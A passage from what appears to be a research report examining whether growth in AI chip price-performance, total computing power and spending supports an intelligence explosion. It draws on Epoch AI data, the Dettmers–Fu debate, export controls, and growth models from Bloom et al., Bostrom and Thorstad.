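Chips became more expensive as they became faster, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance. A dollar bought about 470 times as much 16-bit computing power in 2025 as in 2007. That gain is still several hundred times smaller than the one Kurzweil's yearly doublings would have produced. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, but doing so would add only a few percentage points to the yearly growth rate, too little to close the gap.

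The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips, and large buyers negotiate their own, so Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the models out of the performance-per-dollar calculations. The performance figures are theoretical peaks, which a chip can sustain only briefly. The study also fits an exponential curve, which has a single growth rate, so the fit cannot show whether growth has been speeding up or slowing down.

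### Lower precision and specialised circuits

A supporter of Kurzweil could point to a much faster trend, Huang's law. Named after Nvidia's chief executive, it is the claim that the AI performance of the company's GPUs grew 1,000-fold in eight years. The figure comes from comparing the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraflop/s. That is growth of 138% a year, more than doubling annually.

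However, the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, which can represent up to 65,536 different values, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers, which can represent only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore accounts for a factor of about four. The B200's figure also assumes that the chip can skip at least two in every four numbers because they are zero, which accounts for another factor of two. Putting two pieces of silicon in one package adds a further factor of two. The remaining gain is about 66-fold, or 69% a year.

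A neural network can tolerate imprecise arithmetic because its output depends on sums of many terms, in which small errors tend to cancel. But precision can be halved only twice more from 4 bits before each number is a single bit, and the format loses more of its remaining detail each time. A fourfold gain spread over eight years adds 19 percentage points or more to the yearly growth rate, and that contribution ends when precision can't be halved again. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that precision can keep falling, so they think Huang's law overstates progress.

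Specialised circuits have also contributed a lot. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, each of which multiplied two 4-by-4 tables of numbers and added a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick. Neural network computation consists mostly of such operations. Because one instruction covers so many calculations, the chip can use more of its area and energy for arithmetic and less for handling instructions. Together, Tensor Cores and the hardware for 16-bit numbers introduced in 2016 raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

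Designers can move a given kind of calculation onto specialised circuits only once. Later Tensor Cores handle bigger tables, but when nearly all of a program's arithmetic already runs on specialised circuits, little general-purpose overhead is left to remove. Some of the gain also came from giving low-precision circuits space that could have gone to 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific programs need. As a result, the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's top chips has fallen since it peaked with the H100 in 2022. AMD's leading chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic.

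Without the factor of ten from these steps, the 470-fold gain since 2007 would be 47-fold, and 16-bit price-performance would have grown by roughly 24% a year instead of 41%. As a forecast, 24% is probably too low, because chip makers have replaced exhausted methods before, as when they added cores instead of raising clock speeds. But extrapolating the 41% assumes that designers will find a new method to follow lower precision and Tensor Cores, and that they will find it in time.

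### Epoch AI's rising estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI, has published three estimates of annual growth in price-performance: about 30% in 2024, 37% in early 2026 and 49% in August 2026. The estimates used different methods, so the increase doesn't by itself show the acceleration Kurzweil predicted.

The 2024 estimate covered about 170 devices of many kinds, counted each equally, and separated Tensor Core performance from ordinary performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two in one series because both kinds of circuit share the chip's limited space. The choice hardly affects price-performance growth for 32-bit numbers, which they put at 31% a year and Epoch put at 30%. For 16-bit numbers, they found 41% where Epoch had found 30%. Two groups using similar chips can therefore differ by 11 percentage points even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.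 Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses Epoch's data but counts only 32-bit operations, although AI developers now mostly train in faster, lower-precision formats.

The August 2026 estimate instead measures how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Epoch divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, so chips that sold in larger numbers count for more. It measured performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones has the same performance at either precision, so this measure excludes most of the gain from lower precision. Epoch also adjusted the dollars for inflation. Without that adjustment, the 49% would be 45%.

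The estimate is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence interval is 36–66% a year, which includes its own earlier figure of 37% and the 41% of Del Sozzo and colleagues. Price-performance rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last, or 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose just 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one change of generation are too few to show whether the trend has shifted.

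Epoch's figures for individual chips allow a longer comparison. It estimates that the GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. This also works out at 49% a year, so by this measure growth since 2023 has been no faster than the nine-year average. The path in between was irregular:

| Chip | Year of release | Bit-operations per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Growth per year since previous row |
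|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.06 | |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.63 | about 80% |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.80 | about 13% |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.3 | about 42% |

The growth rates are approximate, partly because the A100 and H100 figures are for sales in 2023, not the year of release. Growth was fastest between 2016 and 2020, when Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, and averaged about 30% a year from the A100 to the GB300. It could appear to be accelerating from the last two rows alone, but it was slower in the second half of the period than in the first.

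Prices also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e does about 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large profit. If competition forced Nvidia to halve its prices, the price-performance of its chips would double without any technical progress.

### Dettmers and Fu on memory and idle chips

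Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped develop low-precision methods for AI, thinks this progress is nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that GPU performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can.) He says manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements: 16-bit precision, Tensor Cores, faster memory, better circuits for moving data, 8-bit precision and finally 4-bit precision. He expects further changes to bring trade-offs, such as faster arithmetic in exchange for more memory. He thinks improvements in how chips work together in a rack could continue, but may run out in 2026 or 2027.

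Dettmers's physical argument is about moving data. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic, but a chip must also move data to the circuits that use it, and he holds that the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. A larger memory takes up more space, so on average its contents are further away and slower to reach. He writes that designers could easily build a chip with enormous arithmetic speed, but its memory could not supply data fast enough to make that speed useful.

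The effect is simple to calculate. If a job requires a certain number of operations and a certain number of bytes from memory, it takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes ÷ bandwidth)

The P100 could do 19 trillion operations a second and fetch 732 billion bytes, so it could do about 26 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. Suppose it runs a language model that stores its parameters, the numbers learned in training, in 16 bits, or two bytes, each. To produce the next piece of text for one user, the chip fetches every parameter and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic circuits are busy about 4% of the time. Serving 26 users together would keep them fully busy, because each parameter fetched then does 26 times as much work. (The calculation ignores the other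 data the model has to fetch.)

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has grown by 32.5% a year, or tenfold about every eight years. A chip on that trend in 2024 would need to serve about 260 users at once to stay busy. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown only about fourfold since 2007, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar has grown 470-fold. For programs limited by memory bandwidth, Dettmers is therefore right that a dollar buys little more than it used to.

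His claim about a 2018 peak is wrong for arithmetic performance per dollar. Epoch's figures show that it more than tripled between the A100 of 2020 and the GB300, using a measure that gives little weight to lower precision. The dates of his six one-off features don't fit either, because three came before the supposed peak. Nvidia introduced 16-bit hardware and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. The data better fit a weaker claim, that price-performance grew unusually fast while Nvidia was introducing those features and has grown more slowly since 2020.

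Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that installed chips have a lot of unused capacity. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical peak, and AI systems answering users often use less than 10%. Fu thinks better software and training in 4-bit precision could recover much of that capacity. He adds that today's models lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips have yet to show their effect.

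If the 20% figure is right, perfect software could make training at most five times as fast on the same chips. At Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years, that equals about four years of hardware progress. Like the gains on Dettmers's list, it is a one-off, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. The last item on that list is training in 4-bit precision.

Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the limits imposed by moving data and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. Their positions overlap more than the titles of their essays suggest. A chip waiting for memory counts as underused, so the low utilisation figures Fu cites for answering users partly reflect the limit Dettmers describes. Software can help by serving more users together, as in the P100 example, and Dettmers himself writes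 that better software could let small operators match the efficiency of the largest ones. They disagree about how much of the idle capacity software can recover. A utilisation figure alone can't settle that, because it doesn't separate time lost to poor programming from time lost to slow memory.

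## The growth of total AI computing power

Total AI computing power depends on spending as well as price-performance. Spending on AI has grown very fast, so the total has risen much faster than transistor counts or FLOP/s per dollar. This growth is the strongest evidence against the claim that hardware growth is steady or slowing.

### Training compute since 2010

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) estimated it for more than 100 notable systems since the 1950s. Until about 2010, it doubled roughly every 20 months, or grew 52% a year, which was about as fast as computers improved. It began doubling roughly every six months, or growing fourfold a year, around 2010 to 2012, when researchers started to train neural networks on GPUs. From then on, as well as using faster chips,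 developers used more of them for each model and ran them for longer.

This was an acceleration, and no single exponential fits the whole record. But the growth rate rose once to a new level, like the jump Nordhaus found around the Second World War, and runaway growth would require the rate to keep rising.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. If that rate had continued, training compute would have grown about 300-million-fold over the next eight years. Sevilla and colleagues later found slower growth using data on more systems. The difference is probably due in part to OpenAI's short series ending with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run.

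Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* currently estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about 360,000-fold in eight years. Epoch's 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold, which includes the fourfold rate that Sevilla and colleagues found after 2010, so the data can't show whether growth has sped up since 2010. Data on the most recent models are also sparse, because companies now disclose little about their training runs. The largest run Epoch has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

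Most of the growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch, the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in computing power by 3.5 leaves 1.43, so cheaper computation contributes about 43% a year, close to Epoch's estimate that chips' price-performance improves by 49% a year. The rest comes from using more chips at once and training for longer.

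### Installed stock and additions

Training compute describes only the largest models. To measure AI hardware as a whole, analysts use either the installed stock, meaning all the AI computing power in existence, or additions, meaning what manufacturers sell in a given quarter. They count both in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same peak computing power. One B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

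In January 2026 Epoch estimated that AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it reported a lower rate, finding that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

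The two estimates are compatible because they cover different periods. Epoch fitted both to quarterly sales, although it described the January figure as growth in total capacity. The January fit includes both the surge of 2023 and the slower growth that followed, so its slope lies between those two growth rates. The October fit starts after the surge.

The figures for 2022 to 2024 in the next table are totals of the chip-by-chip sales in the January data. The 2025 row uses the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that additions grew 2.7-fold that year. The later rows show what would happen if additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and are not forecasts.

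| Year | Additions, million H100-equivalents | Growth in additions | Stock at year's end, million | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6-fold | 1.57 | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 4.1-fold | 6.88 | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | 14.3 | 2.7-fold | 21.2 | 3.1-fold |
| 2026 | 35.8 | 2.5-fold | 57 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 90 | 2.5-fold | 147 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 224 | 2.5-fold | 371 | 2.5-fold |

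(The stock column leaves out chips sold before 2022, which exaggerates its growth in 2023. Additions grew 4.6-fold in 2023 when one compares whole years, but sales in the last quarter were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, which matches Epoch's "roughly 6×".)

The growth of the stock lags behind that of additions and converges on it. Suppose the stock grew by a factor R this year and additions grow by a factor G each year. This year's additions made up a fraction 1 − 1/R of the stock, and next year's will be G times as large, so next year the stock will grow by a factor of

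1 + G(1 − 1/R)

If R equals G, this comes to G, and the growth rate stays there. If G is 2.5 and R starts at 3.1, R falls to 2.7, then 2.6, then 2.5. The stock's growth rate can therefore fall for years while additions grow at a constant rate.

The growth rate of the total stock can also rise when additions grow at a constant rate. For example, if manufacturers add 10 units to a stock of 100 in the first year and then increase their additions 2.5-fold each year, the stock grows by 10%, 23%, 46% and 79% in the first four years. The stock's growth looks superexponential, although the additions follow an ordinary exponential. A rising growth rate in the stock is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless the growth rate of additions is rising too.

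Growth in additions of computing power has not sped up so far. Epoch AI found some evidence in October that it has slowed further since 2024, though the change is not statistically significant. Sales to mid-2026 fit that finding. The peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Combined with the January data, this implies that additions over those four quarters were about 2.2 times those of the previous four. This is only a rough check because it combines two editions of the data.

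A gap between generations of chips could explain the slowdown. Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, about half of what all manufacturers sold in the third quarter of 2025. But that is only one quarter from one supplier, and growth in additions could speed up or slow further when Rubin arrives.

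All these figures are outside estimates that Epoch derives mainly from companies' revenue and other disclosures. The data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, and their chips made up about 25% of the computing power added in the first quarter of that year. Leaving them out throughout lowers growth between mid-2022 and the third quarter of 2025 only slightly, from 3.4-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The data also count chips when manufacturers sell them, not when data centres switch them on. By sales, the stock at the end of 2025 was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch puts the working stock at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay makes the working stock smaller at any date but doesn't change how fast it grows.

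### Faster growth in capacity for AI agents

Peak FLOP/s can also understate what new chips add. Epoch found that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the peak computing power of the stock grew 2.6-fold, while its capacity for "agentic inference" grew 4.6-fold. Inference means running a trained model, and it is agentic when the model works through a task in many steps, for example by writing and testing a program.

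An AI agent's record of what it has read and done can become very long. Epoch's index estimates how many requests with such long records a chip can serve at the same time. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the test request has 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier text. The chips already hold the processed form of that text in memory, and the model handles about 1,000 new tokens.

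This kind of work depends heavily on memory. A chip can fetch a model's parameters once for many users, but each request has its own record of an agent's work, which the chip must fetch separately. Every additional agent therefore takes up more memory and adds to the data the chip must fetch for each new token. The number of agents a chip can serve depends on the size and speed of its memory, how fast it exchanges data with other chips and whether it can use low-precision numbers, as well as on its FLOP/s.

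Nvidia's Blackwell chips improved several of these at once. iXBT reports that in Epoch's model a GB300 has eight times the agentic capacity of an H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. Measured in H100-equivalents, its advantage is only about 2.5-fold. By mid-2026 the Blackwell family supplied 73% of the world's capacity for agentic inference but only 50% of its peak computing power. As companies bought more of these chips, agentic capacity grew faster than FLOP/s.

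The 4.6-fold figure is for theoretical capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.2 to 5.1. When Epoch checked its predictions against a real AI model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If the error is similar for every chip, the growth rate is unaffected. But newer chips often have less mature software, and if that makes them fall further short of their predicted throughput than older chips, the index overstates growth.

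The faster growth is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the growth of the stock should fall towards that rate. Epoch also expects a much smaller gain from the next generation of chips, with Nvidia's VR200 offering about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The jump to Blackwell looks like another one-off gain, as the introduction of Tensor Cores was. But it raised the number of AI agents the world could run by more than the FLOP/s figures suggest.

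### The largest machines and data centres

The computing power of single machines has grown about as fast as total additions of computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Epoch calculates that the two-week run that trained GPT-3 in 2020 would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus. The data are incomplete because owners, particularly in China, don't always announce what they build.

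The computing power of the largest data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch. In August 2024, the largest was a Google site in Nebraska with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Over the next two years, the record passed to sites of xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. By November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

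Growth at the frontier may have sped up from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, but comparing these rates doesn't establish that. One rate is for supercomputers and the other is for data centres, which can hold several supercomputers each, and two years of records set during an investment boom are a short series. Companies can also build a record site by concentrating chips that they would otherwise have spread over several places. This makes it easier to train a very large model but doesn't increase total computing power.

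The plans for the next two years suggest roughly steady growth. As of June 2026, Epoch expected no other site to take the record from Colossus 2 before October 2027, when Google plans to reach 2 million H100-equivalents at its Goodnight site. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million in January 2028. If it does so on time, the record will have doubled about every 7.4 months since August 2024. Measuring over a shorter period would be misleading, because growth looks very slow in the long gap before Goodnight and very fast in the months after it.

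Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for the power capacity of a single site grows more slowly, doubling every ten months (2.3-fold a year). The difference between the two rates means computing power per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 43% a year. The rest of the growth in computing power comes from sites that draw more electricity.

### Spending and price-performance

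The growth of additions can also be split into growth in spending and growth in price-performance. Additions grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.7, so spending on AI chips must be growing by roughly 70% a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 56% of the growth and better or cheaper chips for the other 44%.

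Company accounts provide an independent check. Epoch added up the capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the five "hyperscalers" that run the largest cloud data centres. The total grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the rate expected from the division.

The match is closer than the quality of the data justifies. Capital expenditure includes buildings, cooling and electrical equipment as well as chips, and other companies buy chips too. The confidence interval for price-performance growth is 36–66% a year, so spending growth could be anywhere from 51% to 84%. Still, the division would be badly wrong only if errors in the sales data coincided with errors in the company accounts.

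The same method explains why growth was much faster in 2023. In Epoch's chip-by-chip data, estimated spending in the last quarter of 2023 was about 4.5 times that of a year earlier. Additions grew 5.9-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.3 for price-performance. Chips therefore improved no faster during the surge than they have since. The faster growth came from higher spending, and when spending growth fell from 4.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year, growth in computing power fell too.

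Growth in total AI computing power can speed up sharply, as it did around 2010 and again in 2023. These accelerations happened because people decided to buy more chips, and they did not require AI to design better ones.

A supporter of Good might answer that AI caused the spending, if not the designs. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better models. This is partly right. Epoch reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power every year since 2023. This commercial feedback loop, like the one Kurzweil described, would produce runaway growth if each round of investment earned enough to pay for a proportionally larger one, but the hyperscalers' accounts don't yet show that.

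### How long spending can keep growing

The hyperscalers have paid for most of the construction out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment. According to Epoch, this cash flow is growing by about 23% a year and capital expenditure by 70%, so on those trends capital expenditure overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting date of the fit moves that date by only a quarter or so, but it varies much more between companies. Oracle's capital expenditure had already overtaken its cash flow by June 2026, and Amazon's was about to. On trend, Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028.

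The companies' combined capital expenditure seems to have exceeded their operating cash flow slightly earlier than expected, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% in the year to March, to $148.5 billion, but the amount left after capital expenditure fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

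All five companies can keep investing after their spare cash runs out, because they are profitable and can borrow, sell shares or lease equipment. They increasingly rely on all three, according to FactSet (2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Financial analysts kept raising their forecasts of AI capital expenditure for 2026, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, even as the companies' cash ran down. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic's plans, Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be what limits the leading AI companies in the short term.

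But 70% annual growth can't last long, even if investors are willing to lend. Epoch estimates that total AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world economic output. If it grew 70% a year while world output stayed flat, it would reach 10% of output in a little over four years and 100% in about nine. Ordinary economic growth would delay either point by less than a year. Shortages of memory, chip packaging and electricity could slow growth sooner.

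Computing power will keep growing after spending stops growing. In the table, additions to the stock grow 2.5-fold a year until 2027. If spending then stays flat while price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, the stock will still grow 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.6-fold in 2030, with growth slowing toward 49% a year. That would be much slower than today's rate but still faster than the 41% a year of Moore's law.

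Training compute faces an additional limit because it has grown faster than total AI computing power. It is still far from that limit. If all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could work on one model at a fifth of their peak 16-bit speed, they would finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a day and a half. But if training compute grows fivefold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share doubles every year, and after eight years it would need every AI chip in the world for a full year. Companies would reach the limits of their budgets long before that.

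The leading developers are in a similar position. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In Epoch's example, two companies that start with 20% and increase their share by a third each year have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch adds that annual capital expenditure would have to more than double every year to keep the industry's computing power growing fourfold a year, which is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect growth in computing power to slow within a few years as spending reaches its limit, while supporters of the idea expect AI to raise that limit.

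### Whether people could stop the growth

"Runaway" growth can mean growth that people can't control. Today's growth in AI computing power depends on decisions by a small number of people. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch. No AI system prevents their boards from cutting capital expenditure. If the boards did so, the companies would add computing power more slowly, but only after a delay, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and companies order much of the equipment in advance.

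Governments can also intervene by withholding the land, building permits or grid connections that data centres need. In August 2026, for instance, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Developers may respond to a pause in one state by building in another, so the Texas pause is better evidence that governments can block construction than that they can slow the growth of total computing power.

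Export controls show up more clearly in the sales data. Nvidia designed the H20 as a weaker chip that it could legally sell to China, but in April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it. Epoch estimates that sales fell from about 362,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 153,000 in the second and 17,000 in the third. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip that summer. The fall had little effect on the total computing power sold worldwide, because the H20 had supplied only about 2% of it in the first quarter. China's own chips have not closed the gap so far. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

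Some chips get past the controls, however. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. That is a lot for a smuggling operation but tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend, so smuggling on this scale could weaken a ban without defeating it.

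The usual reply is that competition makes companies unwilling to use the control they have. Each may think that everyone would be safer or richer if the whole industry slowed down, but still prefer to keep building because a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. In 2026, companies kept raising their budgets as their spare cash ran out, and Epoch describes Meta as "spending big to try to catch up". This behaviour fits the competition explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the companies expect the investment to be profitable.

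Competition also weakens the effect of restraint. When chips are scarce, a company that buys fewer leaves more for the others, so total computing power hardly changes. In a similar case in 2026, xAI agreed for commercial reasons to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor.

Companies' unwillingness to stop is a different problem from loss of control, because those that won't stop alone might agree to stop together or obey a law that binds them all. A government can impose such a law on every company in its territory, but it then faces the same dilemma, since it has to decide whether to slow down while other governments don't.

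## The rising research effort behind steady hardware progress

Companies can get more computing power by buying more chips or better ones. Better chips depend on research and development, and chip makers have had to spend far more on it over the decades just to keep improving their products at the same rate. Sceptics cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but in the economic model that describes how research gets harder, acceleration becomes impossible only if research gets harder by more than a certain amount, and chip research has stayed well below that threshold.

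### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Many models of economic growth assume that this productivity is constant, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep a technology growing exponentially forever. The paper tests the assumption on crops, medicines, individual companies and computer chips. For chips, it measures progress by transistor density, which it takes to have grown at a steady 35% a year since 1971 (the continuous rate for a doubling every two years).

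Companies publish R&D budgets but rarely say how many people work on what. Bloom and colleagues therefore added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a degree to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Without the division by income, rising salaries would look like rising effort. The budgets also pay for equipment and materials, so an "effective researcher" in these figures represents a mix of those and labor.

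Research effort measured this way rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since density grew no faster at the end than at the beginning, research productivity fell by the same factor. It declined 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If Moore's law slowed during the period, productivity fell further. Bloom and colleagues kept the estimate of "more than 18 times" in the version published in 2020.

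The size of the increase depends heavily on which R&D counts. A draft that Bloom and colleagues released in January 2017 put it at more than 75-fold. The lowest estimate in the later version, eightfold, weights each firm's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Counting Intel's budget alone gives a 347-fold increase.

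In response to the Intel figure, the blog Nintil asks whether some companies have become worse at research while ideas have become no harder to find. Intel alone is a poor guide. It was three years old in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's R&D, so its budget had a lot of room to grow. Crediting it with the whole industry's progress also makes its early research look far more productive than it was. But it is still fair to ask the same question about the 18-fold figure, which doesn't separate harder problems from worse organisations. The distinction matters for AI because AI researchers might avoid the failings of a badly run company but would face the same physical limits.

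### Thorstad's argument and Bostrom's assumption

Thorstad uses the chip figures in his case against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the fish in the shallows first and each later catch takes longer. Drug research follows the same pattern. It produced over forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

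Thorstad accepts a small part of the reply that artificial researchers might avoid this decline in productivity. Human researchers become less productive partly because each of them has more to learn, and AI handles large stocks of knowledge well. But easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. Thorstad calls this fishing-out and considers it "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a small loss of productivity would become a large one if repeated over many rounds of self-improvement.

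He also uses the figures against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a simple model of an intelligence explosion. In it, intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power (design effort, adjusted for quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement). Bostrom supposed that roughly constant human effort had been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and better software. If intelligence I doubles at regular intervals, the monthly gain grows in proportion to I. Constant effort can produce these growing gains only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I.

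Bostrom then let the system contribute design effort in proportion to its intelligence. If I = 1 is the level at which it contributes as much as its human designers, the model becomes

dI/dt = kI(1 + I), with k = ln 2 / 18 per month

The 1 in the bracket represents the human designers' contribution, and the I represents the machine's. According to the figures Thorstad quotes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18.

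Thorstad objects that research effort rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and that doubling hardware capacity is not the same as doubling intelligence. He is right about both. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising for both hardware and intelligence, and that Bostrom's model would then not even produce exponential growth.

That conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. The effort needed to double density in two years rose 18-fold, but recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one unit. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971 and took 18 times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, and recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion depends on his other objection, that intelligence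 lags far behind hardware.

### A model of research and growth

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and other recent work on AI use a growth model that allows for both rising effort and harder ideas:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 0, research never gets harder.

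*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the returns to research effort as r = λ/β. To estimate r from a period of steady growth, note that the growth rate of A can stay constant only if R^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, this means

λ × (growth rate of R) = β × (growth rate of A)

so r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. It is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort soon grows at the same rate, so r is the same for either.

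Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that a chip twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers. Then R = kA for some constant k, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A makes research 2^β times harder but supplies enough researchers to work 2^λ times as fast. If λ is greater than β, so that r exceeds 1, the added researchers more than offset the added difficulty, and the growth rate rises. This is the accelerating equation from the beginning of the report, with ε = λ − β. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

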